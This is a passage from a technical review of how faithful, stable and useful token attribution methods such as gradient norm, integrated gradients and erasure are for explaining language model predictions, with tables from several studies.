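The way they compared the two labels may have done more harm. For gradient norm, gradient-times-input and erasure, they explained the difference between the two outputs directly. For integrated gradients, they scored the words separately for each label, divided each set of scores by its L2 norm, and then subtracted the foil's scores from the target's. Dividing before subtracting can change how the words rank. Suppose two words score 6 and 8 for the target, and 0 and 1 for the foil. The proper contrastive scores are 6 and 7, so the second word ranks first. The target's scores have a norm of 10 and the foil's have a norm of 1, so dividing first gives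 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which ranks the second word below the first. The result is evidence against this version of integrated gradients, and weaker evidence against the method in general.

#### Does rewriting solve the problem?

Rewritten text was out-of-distribution far less often, although the rate rose to between 5% and 11% on SST-2 when GPT-J was the editor. With the instruction-tuned model, the rankings of the attribution methods were similar across the three editors but conflicted across deletion, masking and the other forms of removal.

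With the fine-tuned model, all the ways of changing the text gave similar rankings, and with each, at most 3.4% of the altered SST-2 texts counted as out-of-distribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning for a single task makes models less sensitive to unusual language, so the altered texts may still have been unnatural.

An editor rewriting a review to make it negative can put "terrible" in almost any gap, whether or not the original word mattered. This may be why random gaps were enough for 22.5% of the reviews. A method's score therefore depends partly on how well it finds places to insert new evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor might exploit shortcuts in the predictor, and they tested only classification, where the next word is one of a few labels.

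### Soft removal and the number of words kept

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat the top k words alike and ignore the rest. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, use "soft" versions that use all the scores, scaled from 0 to 1 and treated as probabilities. In soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, and otherwise its embedding becomes a zero vector. In soft comprehensiveness, the same token has an 80% chance of having its embedding replaced with a zero vector.

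The measures then compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. They use the Hellinger distance, d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

soft sufficiency = max(0, d(all zero) − d(top tokens kept)) / d(all zero)

soft comprehensiveness = d(top tokens removed) / d(all zero)

Here "all zero" means that every embedding is a zero vector. If zeroing them all moves the prediction by 0.8, and keeping the high-scoring tokens reduces that distance to 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75. Higher values are better for both measures.

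Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving high scores to everything, because the test then keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for gradient norm, 19 for gradient-times-input and 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores also got the best soft sufficiency, at 0.132, while the others got 0.086 to 0.089. Because random scores did better by keeping about four times as many words, the test isn't measuring faithfulness.

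#### The correction

They solve this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, α, chosen so that the average score equals a target, π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.53. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps 53% of the words on average. Each method gets its own α, so the expected share of words kept is the same for every method.

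Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and took the area under the resulting curve. They used five datasets: SST-2 and IMDB, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories (TellMeWhy), and biographies to continue (WikiBio). The averages are:

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
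|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

On sufficiency, the three methods are practically tied and clearly better than random. Integrated gradients, with 16 steps, took 6.45 seconds per review on the 8B model, about ten times as long as either of the other methods, but performed no better.

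The comprehensiveness results are less encouraging. On Mistral and the 70B Llama model, the three methods did about as well as random scores. Their lead on the 8B model comes largely from BoolQ, where comprehensiveness is around 2. The measure can exceed 1 if removing some words changes the prediction more than removing all of them. Without BoolQ, gradient norm's lead over random falls from 0.10 to 0.04. On both sets of film reviews, random scores beat all three methods on the 8B model.

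Shifts in attention may be partly responsible. When Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original run, all three methods beat random on comprehensiveness for the 8B Llama model, scoring 0.511 to 0.523 against 0.466. On Mistral, only gradient norm clearly beat random, scoring 0.644 against 0.602.

#### Only with half the words or more

The area under a curve doesn't show where on the curve a method does well. In the SST-2 results for the 8B Llama model, most methods beat random on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the words. On comprehensiveness, some methods beat random only when the test removed about 60% or more of the words.

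When the test kept only the few highest-ranked words, they preserved the prediction no better than a few random words did. Huang and Chan offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. The model may need more context to do the task at all, which would be a limit of the test, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, which would be a failure of the methods. This matters to anyone who looks only at the three or four darkest words in a heat map.

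#### Why two of the methods tie

Gradient norm and gradient-times-input have almost the same sufficiency on every dataset, never differing by more than 0.011 on the 8B Llama model or Mistral. The two methods often disagree, and a likely reason for their similar scores here is that Huang and Chan computed both with Inseq's default settings, which remove the signs from gradient-times-input and make it behave more like a gradient norm. If this explains the similarity, the study provides little evidence about gradient-times-input in its usual form.

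Huang and Chan also proposed their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, though not the best sufficiency. Tuning may partly explain this result, because they chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by trying several options on the same two measures.

The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the soft tests still give the model zero vectors, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may not resemble natural text. The comparison also leaves out erasure.

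### Do the top words beat random words?

*ICE* is a framework for testing explanations. It doesn't propose a new attribution method, so its creators had no method of their own to favour. It measures how often a method's top words preserve the prediction better than the same number of random words do.

In the main example, a model gives a film review a probability of 0.78 of being positive. With only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. The test repeats this calculation with 50 random pairs of words. If the chosen pair preserves more of the signal than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A method that chooses words no better than chance should win about half the time, or slightly less on very short texts, because ties count as losses.

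The study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDB, AG-News and e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It kept the top 20% of tokens in 500 texts per task. It compared attention weights with "gradient" scores but did not specify whether these scores were gradient norms or gradient-times-input.

When the test deleted all the other words, the gradient scores had win rates below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Their average win rate was 55%, compared with 64% for attention weights. The rates varied widely. On e-SNLI, they were 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5% for GPT-2, and on SST-2 they were below 50% for five of the seven models. In the review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the highest-scoring word for Llama 3.1 was "a", which lost to the random words every time.

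Huang and Chan's curves also show no advantage over random when only 20% of the words are kept. The two results support each other, but neither can show whether the explanation or the stripped-down text causes this lack of advantage.

#### How much depends on the replacement

The random words are deleted in the same way as the top words, so comparing the two should cancel some of the damage that deletion causes. The comparison can't cancel all of it if some methods pick words whose removal does more damage, as the Gemma figures suggest.

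*ICE* therefore adds a second version, which fills the gaps with passages from other texts in the dataset, filtered to remove words that give away the label. For Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, the win rate of attention weights fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filler text, while that of the gradient scores fell only from 83.7% to 83.4%. This makes the gradient result more credible than the attention result. On long film reviews, however, filler text usually raised the win rates of attention weights.

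Placeholder tokens made a bigger difference. In a small test with GPT-2 and 100 SST-2 reviews, gradient scores won 52.8% of the time with deletion but only 22.0% when "unknown" tokens replaced the other words. The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. On e-SNLI, GPT-2's gradient scores had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three versions of the question.

The study also checked whether explanations that match human judgement are more faithful. For three models on e-SNLI, it measured how the win rate correlated with the overlap between the top words and the words people had marked. For gradient scores, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.02, so agreement with people did not indicate that the top words mattered to the model.

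#### Integrated gradients on BERT

*ICE* tested integrated gradients only on BERT. On SST-2, the top words from integrated gradients preserved more of the prediction than the top words from the gradient scores (49% against 39%), but on IMDB they preserved far less (15% against 52%). The two methods had similar results on the other three datasets.

The study reports that integrated gradients were significantly better than random in 0% of texts on all five datasets, but its test cannot produce a share between 0% and 10%. With 100 random comparisons per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The study corrects for testing 500 texts at once, so no text counts as significant unless at least 50 reach this minimum. A method that clearly beat random in 8% of texts would therefore be reported as 0%.

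### New methods tested by their inventors

Two other studies from 2026 compare older methods with a new one that the authors designed. The authors also chose the measure, the settings and the older methods, which could favor their own method but doesn't make the results wrong.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines three measures in each score: how much information attention carries from the token to the prediction, how sharply the output curves when the token's embedding changes, and how much masking the token changes the prediction. The second is meant to catch saturated inputs. The third is a kind of erasure, so the objection about removal tests applies to HETA too.

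They used the uncorrected soft measures, on a different scale from Huang and Chan's. On prompts built around related pairs such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", these were the results:

| Model | Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| GPT-J 6B | HETA | 10.3 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HETA | 9.9 | 2.60 |

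HETA's fivefold lead on GPT-J is hard to interpret because the measure doesn't control how many words it removes. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and prompts, HETA scored 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.52, a much smaller difference.

Results can also depend a lot on who runs the test. When Zhao and Shan tested their own method, ReAGent, it easily beat integrated gradients on this kind of prompt. In the HETA study, integrated gradients did better on GPT-J, scoring 1.87 against 1.68 for ReAGent.

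Pramanik and colleagues include plain gradients in only one comparison, which checks scores against the effects of interventions in the model. On GPT-J, the correlation with those effects was 0.41 for "token gradients" and 0.78 for HETA. The main results don't include gradient norm, gradient-times-input or erasure.

Pramanik and colleagues also mixed a passage from a story with a science passage that answers a question, and measured how much more of the total score fell on the science passage than on the story. They state that the scores for each text add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its difference can't exceed 1, but they report 4.80 on GPT-J. The published figures must therefore use some other scale.

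Shilpika and colleagues tested their probabilistic score, which averages over every possible replacement for a word, against five other methods, including gradient-times-input and erasure but not gradient norm or integrated gradients. They compared the methods on comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity. Their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but they report the results only as plots, from seven prompts and six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

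The design also somewhat favors their method. Their deletion test replaces words instead of removing them, which is close to how their score works. They computed the rival scores with Inseq, which by default rescales gradient-times-input scores to add up to 1. Infidelity compares scores with actual changes in the output, so the rescaled scores could do badly even if their proportions were right.

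### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Three of these studies use SST-2, so we can compare different tests on the same task. The table compares gradient scores with random ones. The first two studies use gradient norms, while *ICE* does not specify which kind of gradient score it uses.

| Test | Model | Gradient | Random | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, % of tokens (lower is better) | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 33.5 | 44.6 | Gradient |
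| Rewriting, % of tokens (lower is better) | Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 41.4 | 44.8 | Gradient |
| Corrected soft sufficiency | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.577 | 0.549 | Gradient |
| Corrected soft sufficiency | Mistral 7B | 0.443 | 0.317 | Gradient |
| Corrected soft comprehensiveness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.312 | Random |
| Corrected soft comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B | 0.374 | 0.466 | Random |
| Deletion curve | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.274 | 0.287 | Random |
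| Deletion curve | Mistral 7B | 0.283 | 0.290 | Random |
| Win rate with 20% of tokens kept | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 50% | Random |
| Win rate with 20% of tokens kept | Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 50% | Random |

Gradient norm does best when fluent text replaces the original, or when the test averages over different amounts of text kept. It does worst when the test removes the top-scoring words or cuts the review to a few tokens. Damaged text may make gradient norm look worse at finding important words than it is. Or film reviews may contain many redundant signs of the reviewer's opinion, so the model can do without the top few. The models also differ between the studies, so the table can't separate these explanations.

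On film reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma model, gradient norm predicts the reaction to changed words better than gradient-times-input does, whichever editor rewrites the text. On IMDB with the instruction-tuned version, gradient-times-input does better. Huang and Chan found the two methods nearly tied, but their result doesn't show which is better because of how their software probably computed the scores.

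Erasure has the least evidence, since only Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report figures for it. It did well on SST-2 for both versions of Gemma. That test rewrote words instead of removing them, so these results don't come from the advantage erasure has in removal tests. But on IMDB with the instruction-tuned model, erasure did worse than both gradient norm and gradient-times-input.

Integrated gradients do no better than random on the fine-tuned Gemma model, although on Llama and Mistral they do as well as the methods that need less compute. The number of steps rose from 5 to 16 between the two studies, but the software, the models and the treatment of the foil also changed. Rerunning the rewriting test with more steps, and subtracting the foil's scores before any rescaling, would show how much of the poor result is due to the method itself.

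## How stable are the scores, and how often do the methods disagree?

Suppose we replace "dog" with "puppy" in "Can you stop the dog from", and GPT-2 still predicts "barking" with almost the same probability. If "dog" had the highest score before, we would expect "puppy" to have the highest score now. If "stop" has the highest score instead, either the attribution method is unreliable or the model computed its prediction differently.

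Researchers check whether scores survive four kinds of change:

- a small change to the text that leaves the prediction alone,
- a different model that behaves alike, such as one retrained from another random start or a distilled copy (a smaller model trained to imitate the original),
- different settings, such as the baseline, the number of steps or the numerical precision,
- a longer prompt, when the extra text is irrelevant.

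Settings matter least for gradient norm and gradient-times-input, which have no baseline or steps. For integrated gradients, earlier work reviewed by Sarpong and Commey found that changing from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores. They don't consider this a fault, because different baselines correspond to different questions, unless a study hides its baseline or presents its scores as the only correct ones. That reasoning doesn't justify rounding errors, and the ones Tan and colleagues measured are large enough to swamp a small contrastive erasure score.

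### When the model is what changed

Instability counts against an explanation only if the model still computes its prediction the same way, and an unchanged prediction doesn't guarantee that. For example, a model might output the larger of two inputs, a and b. At a = 1.01 and b = 1, the output is 1.01, and the slope is 1 for a and 0 for b. If a drops to 0.99, the output falls only to 1, but the slopes swap. Both gradient scores then shift all their credit from a to b, and the slopes are correct both times. Shapley values hardly change, going from 0.51 for a and 0.50 for b to 0.495 and 0.505, because they also average over cases where only one input is present.

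Agarwal et al. (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, measure the change in the scores relative to the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. The internal representation probably comes closest to what we mean by the model's reasoning. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, perturbed the output probabilities of text classifiers and found that the explanations barely changed. They suspect that the models are the main source of fragile explanations.

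Stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness. A method that scored each token only by its position in the prompt would pass the "puppy" test perfectly, even though its scores would contain no information about the model.

### Why gradients are noisy

A function can be almost straight while its slope jumps around. For example,

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Moving x by about 0.003 is enough to go from one extreme to the other.

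Deep networks have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey describe how gradients at different inputs become nearly independent, like white noise, as networks get deeper. In piecewise-linear networks, the output is continuous where two pieces meet, but the gradient jumps. An attacker can exploit these jumps to find tiny changes to the input that greatly alter the scores but barely affect the prediction. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is smooth, but its gradient can still change quickly.

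SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, adds random noise to the embeddings n times and averages the gradients:

smoothed g(i) = (1/n) Σ g(i), each measured at x + noise

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 would bring the average slope to within about 0.11 of 1, given enough samples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so averaging 30 samples leaves about 18% of the error of a single sample but takes 30 times the computation. The average is the slope of a smoothed version of the model. More noise makes the scores steadier, but it also brings in points further from the real prompt.

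### Language models and their distilled copies

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn tested gradient-times-input, SmoothGrad with 30 samples and integrated gradients with 100 steps. They multiplied all the gradients by the embeddings, so their SmoothGrad is a smoothed gradient-times-input. They used two recurrent language models and a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters. They replaced each model's final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only masculine or feminine, so that other predictions would not affect the scores.

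They ran three tests:

1. **Grammar.** Among the nouns in the prompt, the highest-scoring one should match the form that the model predicted.
2. **Changed text.** "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should get similar scores, since the genders are the same.
3. **Changed model.** A four-layer distilled copy should give similar scores to the original.

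The table gives the range of the transformer's results across datasets. The grammar figures are the share of cases passed, and random scores pass about half. The other figures are Pearson correlations between two sets of scores.

| Test | Gradient-times-input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.55–0.78 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Changed text | 0.37–0.55 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.48–0.54 |
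| Changed model | 0.10–0.29 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.22–0.45 |

Gradient-times-input did badly, but smoothing helped on every test. This suggests that much of its instability on this transformer was noise. But on the recurrent models, smoothing often made the scores less consistent.

The distilled copy predicts words less well than the original. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 24.9, compared with 18.0 for the original. Some of the differences in the scores may therefore reflect real differences between the models. But SmoothGrad's much higher correlations suggest that the two models share a broad pattern that noise in the single gradients hides.

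Gradient norm appears only in an extra grammar test, where it passed 48% to 67% of cases on the transformer. Smoothing didn't improve its results. The test puts gradient norm at a disadvantage because the method can't give a negative score to a noun that counts against the prediction.

Ding and Koehn also found scores that were consistent but pointed to the wrong noun, and scores that pointed to the right noun but changed elsewhere in the sentence. When they varied the transformer's depth and width, they found no clear trend, so they recommend testing a method on the exact model it will explain.

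### Synonyms and small nudges

Fan Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, measured how stable word rankings are in the worst case. (This is not the Yin of Yin and Neubig.) Their search starts with the highest-scoring word and works down, replacing each word with the synonym that changes the ranking most. It stops when the model's output has moved too far or too many words have changed. Stability is the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

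Their sensitivity test nudges the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and finds the smallest nudge that changes the predicted class, so lower is better. These are the results for BERT classifiers, with 200 texts per dataset:

| Method | Stability, SST-2 | Stability, Yelp | Stability, AG-News | Nudge, SST-2 | Nudge, Yelp | Nudge, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.546 | 1.034 | 1.041 |
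| Gradient-times-input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.814 | 1.363 | 1.379 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 1.350 | 1.251 |
| Erasure | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.655 | 1.135 | 1.330 |
| Random | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | 0.853 | 1.641 | 1.790 |

Random scores have negative stability because the search picks the most different ranking it can find.

Gradient norm did best of these methods on both tests, but the nudge test favours it, much as removal tests favour erasure. When Yin and colleagues removed the top words from SST-2 reviews instead, erasure scored 0.498 on comprehensiveness and gradient norm scored 0.371. The stability result is more convincing because the synonym search doesn't obviously favour gradient norm.

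Gradient-times-input was the least stable of the four methods on BERT, but on a recurrent network its stability was 0.69 to 0.81. Normalisation may be part of the reason. BERT's gradient is almost at right angles to the vector that enters the first normalisation, so their dot product is near zero and can easily change sign. If the embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient turns from (0.1, 1) to (−0.1, 1), the score goes from 0.1 to −0.1 while the norm stays the same. Nobody has tested whether this explains the BERT results, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability could come from the model or the method.

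### A fact hidden in a long text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on long prompts. Each prompt has an instruction, a long irrelevant text containing one hidden sentence that gives a password, and a question asking for the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, they measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that goes to the instruction, the hidden sentence and the question.

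The table gives hit ratios in percent. AtMan is similar to erasure: it weakens the attention paid to each token and measures the effect. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. They did not test integrated gradients or ordinary erasure.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
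| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient-times-input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

With 10,000 tokens, both gradient methods give about 98% or more of the total score to irrelevant text. Much of this is because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens, while the number of relevant tokens in the Llama prompts stays at about 75. A method that always gave each relevant token ten times the score of each irrelevant one would rank all the relevant tokens first, but its hit ratio would still fall from 45% at 1,000 tokens to 16% at 4,000.

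Comparing each method with equal scores removes most of this effect. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, gradient norm on Llama fell from 1.5 times the equal-score figure to 1.2 times, and gradient-times-input fell from 1.6 times to 0.9. On Mistral, gradient norm rose from 1.4 times to 1.6, and gradient-times-input from 1.9 times to 2.5. Both also improved on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both methods were poor at every length, but they got worse only on Llama.

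It's also debatable whether irrelevant words should score zero. The right small change to an irrelevant word's embedding might change the answer, in which case its gradient norm should be positive, and thousands of small norms add up. For gradient-times-input, the hit ratio depends on how the software handled negative scores. Zhang and colleagues also explained the probability of the answer alone. Comparing it with a foil, such as another password, might have lowered the scores of words that merely make the prompt look like English.

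A second experiment depends only on the ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly:

| Method | Half the tokens removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient-times-input | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
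| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

Here the gradient methods are almost as good as ABO at finding the half of a prompt the model doesn't need, but much worse at finding the essential 5%.

ABO, short for attention bias optimization, grew out of an experiment with contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first password in the prompt, but adding a number to the attention matching scores of the second one raised its probability from about 14% to about 40%. ABO turns this into an attribution method:

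1. Give each token one adjustable number, and add it to that token's matching scores in every head and layer.
2. Adjust the numbers to make the target more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them low.
3. Use the final numbers as the scores.

ABO takes 50 to 200 rounds of adjustment per explanation. Its scores show which tokens the model would benefit from attending to more, which isn't quite the same as how much each token contributed. ABO also starts from random numbers, and Zhang and colleagues report that its results vary between runs.

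### Measuring disagreement

Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings one pair of tokens at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

In the earlier three-token example, gradient norm gives the order B, A, C, and the absolute value of gradient-times-input gives C, B, A. Both put B before A, but they order the other two pairs differently, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3. If we keep the signs, gradient-times-input also gives B, A, C, and τ is 1.

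Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared integrated gradients with several other methods, including DeepLIFT, on five classification datasets. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network instead of slopes. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.05 to 0.22. A τ of 0.1 means that the two methods put 55% of pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a recurrent network, τ was 0.25 to 0.87, with the highest values on film reviews.

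These figures can overstate the disagreement. Suppose two methods agree on the top three of 20 words, but order the other 17 at random. Their average τ would be only 54/190, or 0.28. Neely and colleagues show a film review where nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of ablating tokens, using a Gemma 4 model and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was lower when every token was included, probably because most tokens had low scores that were largely noise.

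Looking only at the top words avoids this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, for a recurrent classifier of news articles. Plain gradients and gradient-times-input shared 61% of these words, where chance would give about 25%. For most pairs of methods, though, fewer than a tenth of the top words were in the same position in both rankings.

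### Does disagreement show that a method is wrong?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule to resolve such disagreements, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve them.

The methods often disagree because they measure different things, in which case there is no conflict to resolve. On a dataset of criminal records, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Gradient norm and erasure can disagree for the same reason, as the two rankings of investments did in the earlier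 example.

Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same output, divide the text into the same units, and treat missing words in the same way. They then recommend rerunning each method with more steps or samples to see how much of the difference is numerical error. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

Neely and colleagues compared two methods that both approximate Shapley values, with the padding token as the baseline. On DistilBERT, the correlation between them was only 0.04 to 0.18. Because both methods estimate the same quantity, at least one must be ranking many words wrongly, although the mistakes could be mostly among unimportant words.

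Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. On the BERT models with planted cues, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline agreed with each other, yet both missed more than half of the planted tokens. Changing the model can also produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training. Making the model closer to linear would reduce disagreement, since the contribution methods coincide on linear models, but it wouldn't show which method was right about the original model.

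Choosing between methods requires a test beyond comparing their scores. Tan and colleagues took 60 of the Qwen3 failures they studied and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. With plain gradients, this took 3.7 masked tokens on average and failed in 3.3% of cases. With two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, it took about half as many and never failed.

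## Do the scores help people understand a prediction?

Suppose a heat map of "Can you stop the dog from" shows "dog" in the darkest colour. What a reader can conclude depends on the method behind the colours. If the scores explain the logit for "barking", a score of 2 for "dog" means:

| Method | Meaning of a score of 2 | Has a sign? | Total of all the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | A nudge of length 0.01 to the embedding can raise the logit by up to about 0.02 | No | No useful meaning |
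| Gradient-times-input | Lengthening the embedding by 1% raises the logit by about 0.02 | Yes | The slope when all the embeddings lengthen together |
| Integrated gradients | "dog" gets credit for 2 of the logit's change from the baseline | Yes | The whole change from the baseline |
| Erasure | The logit is 2 lower without "dog" | Yes | No useful meaning, unless the words act independently |

Erasure scores are the easiest to compare between prompts. If they measure changes in log-probability, a score of 2 always means that removing the word divides the target's probability by e², or about 7.4. Integrated gradients can be compared only if both prompts use the same kind of baseline, and even then the model's output at the baseline may differ. Gradient norms depend on the lengths of the vectors that the model normalises. Scores rescaled to add up to 1 can't be compared, since the average is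 17% in a six-token prompt and 0.1% in a 1,000-token prompt.

Each score is easy to misread in its own way:

- **Gradient norm.** A high score for "dog" doesn't mean that "dog" supports "barking". Reversing every slope would leave the norm unchanged.
- **Gradient-times-input.** A score of 2 doesn't mean that the logit would fall by 2 without the word. On the earlier parabola, the score was twice the real drop.
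- **Integrated gradients.** A positive score doesn't mean that strengthening the word would raise the logit. Let c be how much of the embedding is present, and f(c) = 4c − 3c². The output goes from 0 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1, so the score is 1, but the slope at c = 1 is −2.
- **Erasure.** Scores of 3 and 2 don't mean that removing both words would lower the logit by 5, because the words may repeat each other or work only together.

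Colours can distort even a correct reading. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), laypeople looked at coloured Wikipedia sentences and rated the importance of one randomly chosen word in each. The words next to it influenced their ratings. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tested whether word length also distorts people's readings, since a longer word has a larger coloured area.

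### Can people predict GPT-2's choice?

Yin and Neubig tested whether heat maps help people predict what GPT-2 will do. They recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and chose 20 pairs of easily confused words. Half the pairs came from BLiMP, and the other half were words that GPT-2 often mixed up on Wikipedia text, such as "wine" and "grape". Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, which gave 4,000 answers.

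For each sentence, the student saw the text before the missing word and the two candidates. Except in the control condition, the student also saw a heat map explaining GPT-2's choice. The student guessed which word GPT-2 preferred and said whether the explanation had helped. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so someone who always picked the correct word would score 50%. Yin and Neubig left out gradient norm because it has no direction, and they didn't test integrated gradients.

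| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was right | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient-times-input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient-times-input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

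The effects are small: the percentages fit 800 answers per condition, so the best explanation produced 34 more correct answers than no explanation. If all the answers were independent, that gain of 4.2 points would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The answers also weren't independent, because a student kept the same type of explanation for all 40 sentences of a word pair. Each condition therefore has only about 20 combinations of student and pair, and a few hard pairs could shift the result. Yin and Neubig don't report a separate test against the control condition.

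They did test the effect of adding a foil, using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. It is unclear whether foils help more when GPT-2 is right or when it is wrong. In the raw figures, foils helped when GPT-2 was wrong and made little difference when it was right. The statistical model gives the opposite result, a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and no significant effect when it was wrong.

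The students found it hardest to predict GPT-2's mistakes. On those sentences, they did slightly worse than chance without an explanation and reached only 52% with the best explanations. This is discouraging for developers, who often want an explanation because the model has made a mistake.

Foils affected students' opinions more clearly than their accuracy. They raised the share of erasure explanations that students called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%. Students were more accurate when they found an explanation useful. With contrastive erasure, for example, their accuracy was 70.5% when they found the explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't. This could mean that students recognised good explanations, or that easy sentences made explanations look good.

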